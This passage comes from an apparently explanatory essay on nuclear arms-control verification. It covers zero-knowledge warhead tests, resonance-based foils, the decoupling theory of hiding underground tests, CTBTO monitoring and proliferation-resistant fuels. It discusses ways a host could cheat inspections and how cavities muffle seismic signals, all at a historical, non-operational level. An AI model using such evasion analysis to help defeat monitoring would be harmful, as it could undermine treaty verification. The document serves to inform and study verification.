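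Because she chooses at random, a cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a review by Sandia National Laboratories, gives the chance of catching the host after N rounds as 1 − 0.5ᴺ. More rounds also make it more likely that an honest host will fail one through random variation. The last column of the table assumes that an honest host fails 5 per cent of rounds.

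| Rounds | Chance of catching a cheating host | Chance that an honest host fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 7 | 99% | 30% |

Testing more items at once catches a cheat faster. With one genuine warhead and nine fakes, the host's best plan succeeds only if the inspector pairs the one genuine preload with the genuine warhead, a one-in-ten chance. Real measurements also miss some mismatches. If they miss 10 per cent, the host's chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Philippe and colleagues think this may be low enough to deter cheating. A second round reduces that chance to under 4 per cent.

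### Why the noise matters

Bubble counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or about 32 for an average of 1,000. A fake that changed the count at one detector by 20 would therefore usually pass a single test, while one that changed it by 200 would be obvious. Longer exposures help because the difference grows in proportion to the exposure but the noise grows only with its square root, so quadrupling the exposure makes the test twice as sensitive.

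The noise could also reveal the warhead's design. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles, the total would still average 1,000, but all its random variation would come from the warhead's 300 bubbles. The standard deviation would be about 17, compared with about 24 at a position where the warhead adds 600. An inspector who saw enough results could reconstruct the radiograph from these differences, even though every average was the same.

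The protocol avoids this because the host creates the preload with neutrons, so the preload has its own random variation. Variances (the squares of standard deviations) add, so 700 from the preload plus 300 from the warhead gives 1,000 at this detector, and 400 plus 600 gives 1,000 at the other detector. For a matching item, neither the average nor the noise depends on what is in the container.

### The 2016 experiment

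Philippe and colleagues tested the physics at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead, with a single row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They measured each arrangement ten times and added up the results, which gave an N_max of 1,191 bubbles.

They compared five arrangements with the reference pattern. The P-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

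| Object under the hood | P-value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.47 |
| Mirror image of the reference | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

The identical object produced the flat result the theory predicts, and three of the fakes were unmistakable. The replaced cube would fail a test that rejects anything below 0.05 but pass one that rejects only results below 0.01. A host worried about false alarms might well prefer the 0.01 threshold. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test or using a stricter standard for changes this small.

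The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It measured every object against the reference preload, so it didn't test the inspector's random choice. That choice depends on simple probability, so the bigger gap is that these results don't show how well the method would work on a complicated object containing fissile material.

### Isotopes and a secret foil

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hides the secret in a piece of metal instead of a preload. Their method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs high-energy X-rays at a few precise energies and then emits radiation. Each isotope absorbs at a different set of energies, so a fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes would give a different signal.

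A broad beam of X-rays passes through the warhead, which removes some of the radiation at energies specific to its isotopes. The beam then hits an "encrypting foil" containing some of the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. A detector measures the radiation that the foil emits. This signal depends on both the warhead and the foil, and the inspector can't separate their contributions. But she can compare it with the signal from a reference warhead measured with the same foil. If the signals agree from several random angles, she accepts the warhead as genuine.

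Vavrek reports an experiment in which the method distinguished stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads with high confidence, in measurement times realistic for an inspection. When the group first published the idea in 2016, its leader, R. Scott Kemp, called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system" in a tweet quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Kemp's claim is a strong one for a method that researchers have tested only on stand-ins.

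Related versions use neutrons instead of X-rays. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated one in 2018 in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, and Engel and Danagoulian demonstrated it experimentally a year later in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They point out that the combined signal could give an inspector an upper limit on how much of a material the warhead contains, because the warhead can't contain more than the warhead and filter do together. The host can make the filter thick enough for the limit to be useless. The method isn't quite zero-knowledge, but a host might accept it if the limit revealed nothing that outsiders didn't already know.

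In 2026, Fichtlscherer and colleagues examined another possible leak, asking whether someone with enough MIT measurements could reconstruct the measured object. Each measurement produces a single number instead of an image, which helps protect the warhead's shape. In a computer simulation, 1,030 readings with 1 per cent noise were enough to reconstruct simple, symmetrical test objects. The simulation left out the encrypting foil and assumed that the observer knew the object's centre and symmetry, so it doesn't show that the MIT method is broken, but it suggests that a treaty should limit how many readings an inspector can take.

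### How the inspector knows that the reference is genuine

In September 2014 Sandia brought together specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control to examine the zero-knowledge protocol. They objected mainly that it proves only that the items match each other. Marleau and colleagues note that the items could all match perfectly because each was equivalent to an empty container. Besides a match, the inspector needs at least one object that she already knows is a warhead, which they call the "hidden authenticated standard". The MIT method has the same requirement.

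In the 2014 proposal, the reference could come from a deployed weapon, since a state presumably wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes. Marleau and colleagues replied that a host might install a fake in advance if it knew where the reference would come from. To get around this, they suggested letting the inspector pick several warheads at random from a large missile force and compare them with each other. Philippe and colleagues likewise write that the reference could come from active delivery systems "at the inspector's designation".

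Random selection makes this deception hard to carry out without severely weakening the host's own forces. If half of a country's missiles carried identical fakes, the chance that five random picks would all be fakes is about 3 per cent. Any mixture of fakes and real warheads among the picks would show up as a mismatch. For a 90 per cent chance of deceiving the inspector, the host would need fakes on about 98 per cent of its missiles, which would practically disarm it. Random selection therefore seems a good safeguard for long-range missiles. It is less convincing for short-range weapons that stay in storage in peacetime, since a fake in a storeroom does not reduce the host's military strength.

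Even after inspectors find a genuine reference warhead, it has to be present at every later comparison, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues emphasise in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a shorter version of the review. Inspectors would therefore need to maintain continuity of knowledge of it, perhaps for decades, using the same seals and cameras that sometimes fail in ordinary safeguards. The Sandia team asked whether another protocol could compare a warhead with a reference that was present only at the start of the treaty, or whether someone could prove that no such protocol exists.

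The review also found that a failed test can leak secrets. A total that isn't flat shows part of the preload, which is the negative of the warhead's radiograph. A slightly misaligned object leaves faint edges in the pattern, and these could add up over many inspections even if each one passed. If the beam never came on, the inspector would see the entire preload. This risk is a useful deterrent to cheating, since an attempt may expose the host's own secrets, but an accident could expose an honest host's secrets in the same way.

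It also makes the equipment hard to test. An inspector would want to see it reject something that isn't a warhead, but a rejection is the result that leaks information. The Sandia team suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector sees whether any count is wrong but not where. The team wasn't sure that revealing even the spread of the counts would be harmless. The host could instead look at the result before the inspector does, but a host that can withhold results regains much of the control that the random choice took away.

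The team also had doubts about the comparison with cryptography. Computers can repeat a cryptographic test thousands of times, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and the team thought more than a few dozen per warhead was unrealistic. Cryptographers also usually want a proof that convinces only the person who took part, but other countries would want evidence that the two sides hadn't faked the inspection together.

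The team still thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable, whatever instrument the two sides used. In most earlier schemes the host controlled the whole measurement, which protected its secrets but gave the inspector little reason to believe the result.

### Checking a warhead without a reference

A team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has tried to verify warheads without a matching reference. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that comparison with a template risks revealing secrets about the template and works only for warheads of the same design. They trained a neural network on simulated measurements. It uses the results of a random, interactive inspection to judge whether an object is a real warhead. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the project had completed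 only its first step, and the team withheld specific data because warhead designs are classified.

That secrecy is understandable, but a network that recognises warheads in general must have learned something about what they have in common, so the network itself might be a secret. If only one country has seen the training data, the other has to trust that the network wasn't trained to accept a particular fake. The random choice in the Princeton protocol avoids the need for this kind of trust.

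*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) proposes running a neural network on warhead measurements that stay encrypted throughout the calculation. This would protect the measurements once they were encrypted, but the two sides would still have to trust the detector that collected them.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for exchanging protected data about warheads and tracking them between inspections. It presents the system as a complement to inspections, noting that the physical zero-knowledge methods rely on special hardware and one-time measurements. The system's records can cover where a warhead was last year, which a physical test can't show, but they can't prove that a particular object is a warhead.

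### No treaty to use it

No treaty in force requires anything like these methods. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic weapons and allowed on-site inspections, but Russia suspended the inspections during the war in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. The treaty lapsed in February 2026, after President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

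The American, Russian and Chinese presidents came closest to progress when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that giving up half of an arsenal was "hard to do psychologically" (The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). China has long argued that the two larger powers should cut their arsenals first.

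Even the more hopeful proposals wouldn't need warhead verification. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries could warn each other before missile launches, open crisis centres, or perhaps each promise to keep no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers ready for use. According to the paper, the promise could become unstable without formal verification. But inspectors could check it by counting launchers, as they did under New START.

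The method would become necessary if states agreed to limit all their warheads, including those in storage, or to dismantle some under supervision. At the beginning of 2025, nine countries had about 12,100 warheads. A limit on the total would also require confidence that no country had hidden any, and the zero-knowledge protocol can test only the objects that a host chooses to present. Checking declared warheads and finding undeclared ones would therefore be separate problems, as they are for nuclear material.

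### Publishing the whole method

Understanding the zero-knowledge protocol doesn't help either side cheat, because its designers assumed that both would know everything about it except the host's preload and the inspector's next choice. The host still can't predict the inspector's random choice, and the inspector still sees only a flat result. Announced random inspections are also unpredictable to the host, but the protocol protects the host's secret as well.

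Openness also helps people find mistakes. Sandia published its objections, Philippe and colleagues took up some of them, and Fichtlscherer and colleagues released the software they had used to reconstruct objects. A host can use that software to work out how many readings to allow. Cryptographers come to trust an encryption method in a similar way, after many people have publicly tried and failed to break it.

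This reasoning applies less fully to any particular instrument than to the protocol. Philippe and colleagues assume that every significantly different object will look different from at least one angle at one neutron energy. If an instrument had blind spots, a list of them would help a dishonest host, so anyone who found a blind spot would have reason to tell the instrument's designers before publishing it.

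A question-answering system might help most with the theory. It could try to answer the Sandia team's question about a reference that is no longer present, or prove how much a jumbled set of detectors can reveal. This is conjecture, but a mathematical proof would suit a system that its keepers didn't fully trust, because experts in both countries could check each step without trusting the system or each other. The system might also find blind spots in the instruments and suggest measurements to remove them. Bubble detectors are simple enough for both governments to build and test, so cost looks like a smaller obstacle than it is for large antineutrino detectors. But there is no agreement to count warheads. In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston urged researchers to develop the technology in time for the next round of negotiations, which had not begun by the end of 2026.

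## Detecting nuclear tests and the discovery of decoupling

Countries usually want to test new kinds of nuclear weapons, so a ban on test explosions would slow their development, provided that other countries could detect violations. By 1958 public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain towards such a ban. Explosions in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect, but underground ones were much harder, and research on detecting them soon led to a published theory of how to hide them. This is probably the clearest case of defensive research producing an idea for evasion in the history of nuclear verification.

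### The 1958 conference of experts

On 1 July 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether a network of instruments could police a test ban. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, calls it in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists had very little evidence about underground tests. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that only one contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.)

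An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the experts needed a way to tell the two apart. They relied on the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, should first push the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground should first drop at some stations. This method later proved very unreliable, because background noise often hides the first movement.

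The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The American physicists Richard Latter and Harold Brown calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent. The Soviet side expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100.

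The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan, and formal negotiations began that October. Edward Teller, an American physicist and the best-known opponent of a ban, complained that the experts had not considered deliberate cheating.

### Albert Latter's theory

On 30 March 1959, Richard's brother Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, published the theory of decoupling. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would produce much weaker seismic waves, because the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. They calculated that the signal could be up to 300 times weaker. With that reduction, the Geneva network could have missed an explosion twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

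Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that RAND developed the theory "at Teller's suggestion", so the idea was not simply an accident of detection research. Albert Latter was also a declared opponent of a ban and had written a book with Teller. But the theory did not depend on opposition to a ban. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, joined Latter in defending it at the talks.

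RAND was improving detection as well. In *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*, Frank Press, a seismologist in the American delegation, credits RAND with showing how to lower the monitoring limit from 20 kilotons to about 5, and also with discovering how to hide explosions. He found it interesting that one organisation had produced both the greatest gain and the greatest loss in detection. Anyone who studies a detection network closely enough to improve it will probably find out how it can fail, whatever their motive.

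### How decoupling affected the talks

The negotiators learned about decoupling just as they received other bad news. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected. The delegation now thought Penney's network could identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

Soviet and American scientists met again in November and December 1959 and could not even agree on what the Nevada data meant. According to Barth, the Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude M to its yield Y in kilotons by

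M = 3.65 + log Y

while the Soviet scientists excluded some of the data and preferred

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the two formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this difference greatly changes the estimated number of earthquakes larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American scientists estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000. Each side's estimate suited its government's position, although Barth found no evidence that either side disbelieved its own arguments.

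The Soviet delegation at first refused to discuss decoupling. One of its seismologists then argued that a cavity would make almost no difference to the signal, and another argued that it might strengthen it. The head of the delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" Richards and Zavales report that after several meetings the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said that nobody had proved it could work in practice.

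The next dispute was over whether to study decoupling by experiment. In May 1960 the Soviet scientists agreed to a joint research programme but refused to include any decoupling experiments, because they thought it immoral to look for better ways to hide explosions. Press replied that there would be doubts about any treaty until scientists understood the problem. Both sides had a point. The experiments would have helped a violator as well as the monitors, but the theory was already known, and refusing to do the experiments would not have changed that.

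Bethe proposed countering decoupling with unmanned instruments a few hundred kilometres apart, which would be close enough to detect decoupled explosions and could transmit their readings without foreign staff. Press thought the plan was sound, but it needed far more equipment on Soviet territory than the Soviet government would allow.

The negotiators came fairly close on other points. In early 1960 both sides accepted the idea of banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but they still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In March a US Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that decoupling could weaken seismic signals by a factor of 200. Kennedy also seemed unlikely to get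 a complete ban through the Senate.

That summer the three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. Decoupling was only one reason the treaty left these tests out. The Nevada data had already weakened confidence in the network, and the Soviet government disliked foreign inspections for reasons unrelated to decoupling. But decoupling gave opponents of a complete ban an argument that was hard to answer, because monitors could not cite a lack of signals as evidence that nobody was cheating.

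### Salmon and Sterling

The first experiments used chemical explosives. Small British tests in 1959 and an American series in 1960 seemed to support the theory, though the American tests reduced the seismic signal by a factor of less than 300. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner had already estimated that the reduction would probably be only about tenfold.

The United States then tested the theory with nuclear explosives in Mississippi. It set off the Salmon explosion in October 1964 and the much smaller Sterling explosion in December 1966, inside the cavity that Salmon had left. Sterling's seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than expected from the same explosion without a cavity. Latter had been right about the principle but had overestimated the effect by about a factor of four, while the Berkner panel had underestimated it by a larger factor.

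The experiment did not show that a country could do this secretly. Salmon was easy to detect, so anyone who made a cavity the same way would be detected before the hidden test. Digging a cavity instead was also difficult. Richards and Zavales describe an American plan from 1962 to prepare one in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not begun construction, even though it did not need to hide the work.

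### How the monitors caught up

The problem that had seemed hardest in 1958, telling explosions from earthquakes, had a fairly simple solution. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but in different proportions. In Nevada, an earthquake's surface waves were on average more than six times as large as those from an explosion with equally strong interior waves. Seismologists noticed the difference in the early 1960s, too late to affect the treaty.

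According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s. Much of the earlier pessimism had been mistaken. Romney had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but the actual number was about zero. The proposed limit of magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site.

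In 1996 countries agreed the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, which is designed to have 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney proposed. Fifty send data continuously and the other 120 supply it on request. The system has three other networks: one detects sound in the oceans, one detects infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) in the air, and one samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

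The four technologies make up for each other's weaknesses. Seismic stations can locate an underground explosion, but a small nuclear explosion and a large chemical one can produce very similar signals. Radioactive xenon is good evidence of fission, but reactors and medical isotope plants also release it. It also drifts with the wind, so analysts need the seismic record to know when and where to look. Ground movement from an underground explosion also produces infrasound, which gives a separate check on the location. The ocean network can detect explosions of ten tons or less anywhere in the world's seas, which makes it hard to evade detection by testing under water.

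Decoupling weakens the seismic signal but does not stop fission from producing radioactive gases such as xenon. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US National Research Council report, found that xenon may be detectable off site after at least half of tests near one kiloton or larger, even when the testers are experienced. Gas can also seep out over a longer period. Inspectors with unobstructed access to the right place would very probably find evidence of any explosion larger than about 0.1 kilotons.

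The report's main finding on concealment is that a country testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay under one kiloton to keep the chance of detection below 10 per cent, even if it decoupled the explosion completely. The committee considered Russia and China the most capable of hiding a test. Less experienced countries would face high costs, practical difficulties and uncertainty about whether the concealment would work. That uncertainty is a considerable deterrent, because a government learns how well it has hidden an explosion only after setting it off.

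Small hidden tests might still help an experienced nuclear power modernise its weapons. But the committee thought Russia and China were unlikely to deploy strategic weapons well outside their past designs without several tests of more than a kiloton, which monitors would probably detect. Decoupling therefore leaves a gap in monitoring, but a much smaller one than negotiators feared in 1959.

### Sorting earthquakes by machine

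Seismologists also train machine-learning systems to tell explosions from earthquakes. These systems can combine many features of a seismic record instead of relying on one ratio, which should help most with small events whose surface waves are too faint to measure.

Low base rates make nuclear tests hard to pick out from earthquakes, just as they make hidden sites hard to find in satellite images. Richards and Zavales give about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. A classifier that mistook 1 per cent of them for explosions would raise 75 false alarms a year, which analysts could probably check by hand. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so at magnitude 3 the same classifier would raise about 750 false alarms a year. Decoupling weakens an explosion's seismic signal, so analysts would have to look for it among these more numerous small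 earthquakes.

Training data are another problem, because the public record contains hardly any decoupled nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States used conventional explosives in a tunnel in 2026 to imitate one, with the aim of getting better at spotting such tests. Monitors still need experiments on decoupling more than sixty years after the Soviet scientists refused to study it.

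### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 the US under-secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the head of the CTBTO, Rob Floyd, responded the same day. He said that the monitoring system "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this conclusion.

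Another American official later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion near China's Lop Nor test site, and that it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, according to a Reuters report relayed in Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020*. The CTBTO said the data were insufficient to confirm the claim. TAG24's *China responds to nuclear test allegations from the US* reported that China's disarmament ambassador called the accusations "entirely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. In 2025, President Trump had called for American testing to resume.

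The CTBTO's statement does not disprove the accusation. Floyd said the system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so a test in the low hundreds of tons might go undetected even without decoupling. A faint signal at one station does not prove a nuclear test either. The United States has better monitoring equipment than the CTBTO, but the National Research Council notes that secrecy limits how far the country can use the results in diplomacy.

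Decoupling has made this kind of dispute harder to settle. An accuser can cite it to explain why the signal was so weak, and the accused cannot prove that it did not hide a larger explosion. An inspection could provide better evidence, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Bernstein and colleagues listed eight countries whose ratification was still needed in 2020, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, raising the number to nine.

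### Showing that an explosion was not nuclear

Governments also set off large chemical explosions at former nuclear test sites, often to improve monitoring, and these can look suspicious. Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, calculated whether the host country could reassure others that an explosion wasn't nuclear by placing an antineutrino detector near it. Detecting secret tests this way from long range is impractical, but here the host would cooperate and everyone would know the time and place.

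Fission in an explosion is over within about a microsecond, and a burst of antineutrinos follows. The detector would count for ten seconds, which is long enough to catch nearly half the detectable signal and short enough that background events would usually be absent. If an explosion would produce λ detectable events on average, the chance of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−λ)

When the expected number of events, λ, is 3, the chance that the detector registers none is 5 per cent. If it registers none, observers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any amount of fission that would produce three or more events on average. The method also needs a background of less than one event every 200 seconds. The above-ground PROSPECT detector has already achieved a slightly lower rate.

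The study covers chemical explosions equivalent to ten tonnes of TNT, about the largest that the United States has used in recent experiments in Nevada. A detector of about ten tonnes, roughly 20 m away, could show that such an explosion was not entirely fission. In a separate example, a detector of about the same mass 10 m away could show that fission supplied no more than 10 per cent of the energy. By the study's scaling rule, the explosion would fracture rock out to about 17 m, so the detector at 10 m would need very careful engineering.

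These results depend on simulation, because nobody has observed antineutrinos from a nuclear explosion. Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues also assume that the detector registers 90 per cent of the reactions inside it. The San Onofre reactor detector registered about 11 per cent, and at that efficiency the ten-tonne detector would need to be about eight times heavier. Several newer detectors have exceeded 50 per cent.

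The method cannot check subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Open estimates put the fission yield that separates these from prohibited tests below the equivalent of one gram of TNT. Ruling out a yield of even one kilogram would take a detector of about 500,000 tonnes. A cube that size would be about 80 m across, so most of it would be far from the experiment even if one wall were right beside it. Agreements to open test sites to visitors look more promising.

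As with reactor monitoring, publishing the method carries little risk, because a cavity that muffles seismic waves does not stop antineutrinos.

### Whether publishing decoupling did harm

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the years before 1963. The theory appeared when a complete ban still seemed possible, and officials used exaggerated estimates of its effect to argue that monitoring could not work. If it affected the outcome even slightly, it may have contributed to three decades of underground testing. It also gave every country that might want to cheat a method that some might not have thought of.

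But secrecy would also have caused problems. The Soviet Union had physicists who could follow the theory within a few meetings and might well have worked it out themselves. American negotiators could hardly have asked for a denser network without explaining what it was for. A treaty based on the original Geneva network would have had a weakness that only some of the people relying on it knew about, and discovering it after a suspected violation could have done more damage than discussing it beforehand.

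Publication also helped to increase funding for monitoring. The Berkner panel, which the government set up in response to both the Nevada data and decoupling, recommended spending much more on seismology. Federal support had been about $0.7 million a year, and Barth writes that it rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standardized seismic stations, whose earthquake records also helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics. No one can say how much of this would have followed from the Nevada data alone. Still, the regional stations that now make decoupling difficult do much the same job as those Bethe proposed to counter it.

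Publishing the theory probably hurt the chances of a treaty in the short run but helped verification in the long run. The National Research Council concluded that a better understanding of decoupling would probably make hidden tests easier to detect. That benefit took decades because someone had to build the stations and governments had to accept them, while the theory was available to everyone immediately.

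A question-answering system asked how to improve a monitoring network might similarly discover a way to defeat it. This is conjecture, but Latter's case suggests that the system's operators should ask for countermeasures before publishing the weakness, and find out how long they would take to install. Bethe had a technical answer to decoupling by 1960, but it depended on Soviet permission to install monitoring stations.

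## Fuels meant to be useless for weapons

A fuel that worked in a reactor but was useless in a weapon would leave inspectors with much less to do. American officials and scientists considered a similar idea in 1946, and reactor companies still advertise versions of it. Switching to new fuels has removed weapons material from dozens of sites, but nobody has found a fuel that needs no safeguards.

### The 1946 proposal

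In March 1946 a board of consultants advised the US State Department to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and to license the safe work to countries and companies. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It suggested that "denaturing" nuclear material could widen the range of work that was safe to license. Manufacturers denature alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable, and the board had in mind an additive that would make nuclear material useless for weapons.

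The public soon overestimated how much safety this would provide. To clear up the misunderstanding, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, brought together twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer, who had helped write the plan. Their statement appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press notice dated 9 April, twelve days after the plan itself became public.

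The scientists explained that denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical methods can't remove the additive. Removing it takes an enrichment plant like the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The scientists estimated that a country would need one to three years to build such a plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had one might need only months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. They concluded that denaturing "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

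So denaturing could delay a weapons programme, but only if inspectors could also rule out hidden enrichment plants. Ruling them out is still one of the hardest tasks in verification, and enrichment plants have become much more compact since 1946.

### The reviews of the late 1970s

Interest in safer fuels revived after 1974, when India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. That year dozens of countries began the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran until 1980 and compared ways of fuelling reactors and dealing with spent fuel.

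The evaluation found that technical measures could do a lot to prevent theft but much less to stop a government that had decided to build weapons. A parallel American review favoured the "once-through" cycle, in which power stations use low-enriched uranium and store the spent fuel without reprocessing it. Neither review identified a fuel that could replace inspections.

### Four barriers and the people they hinder

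Designers have proposed four main barriers. Their value depends heavily on the adversary, because a government can build industrial plants and shield its workers from radiation, while a group of thieves usually can't.

| Barrier | How it works | Who it hinders most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopic dilution | Mixes the fissile isotope with another isotope of the same element | Thieves, and states without enrichment plants | An enrichment plant can reverse it |
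| Heat | Adds an isotope that gives off a lot of heat | Adversaries with little technical skill | International rules exempt only extreme mixtures |
| Radiation | Makes the material dangerous to approach | Thieves | It fades, and a state can work behind shielding |
| Chemical form | Locks the material inside something that is hard to take apart | Thieves who are short of time | It adds delay but doesn't make the material unusable |

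The radiation barrier is easy to overestimate because it is strongest when the fuel has just left the reactor. Under IAEA guidance, states may guard some fuel less strictly while its unshielded radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. After the first years, most of that radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, so a tenfold decline takes about a century. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a chapter of an American expert review of advanced reactors, reports that a typical spent fuel assembly stays above about this threshold for well over a hundred years. If the threshold is ten times higher, the protection lasts less than fifty years. Stored spent fuel therefore becomes easier to steal as it ages.

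American agencies disagree about how much protection a chemical barrier provides. The Department of Energy lowers its rating of plutonium that makes up 10 per cent or less of a mixture, unless it can be separated by simple mechanical means. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, makes no allowance for this kind of dilution.

The IAEA's security guidance sorts fresh material into categories, and Category I needs the heaviest protection. The limits for uranium apply to the uranium-235 or uranium-233 it contains.

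| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unless more than 80% is plutonium-238 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
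| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Isotopic dilution earns uranium a much lower category, but it makes no difference to plutonium until the mixture is almost pure plutonium-238.

### Low-enriched uranium

Low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power stations, is the most successful denatured material. It is diluted with uranium-238, so thieves would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it.

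Dilution does not block the plutonium route, because the uranium-238 added to keep fresh fuel from being used in weapons also provides more material for making plutonium. However, the radioactivity of spent fuel makes that plutonium hard to reach, which is why the National Academies committee still rates the once-through cycle as more resistant to proliferation and theft than any cycle with reprocessing.

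### Plutonium with added plutonium-238

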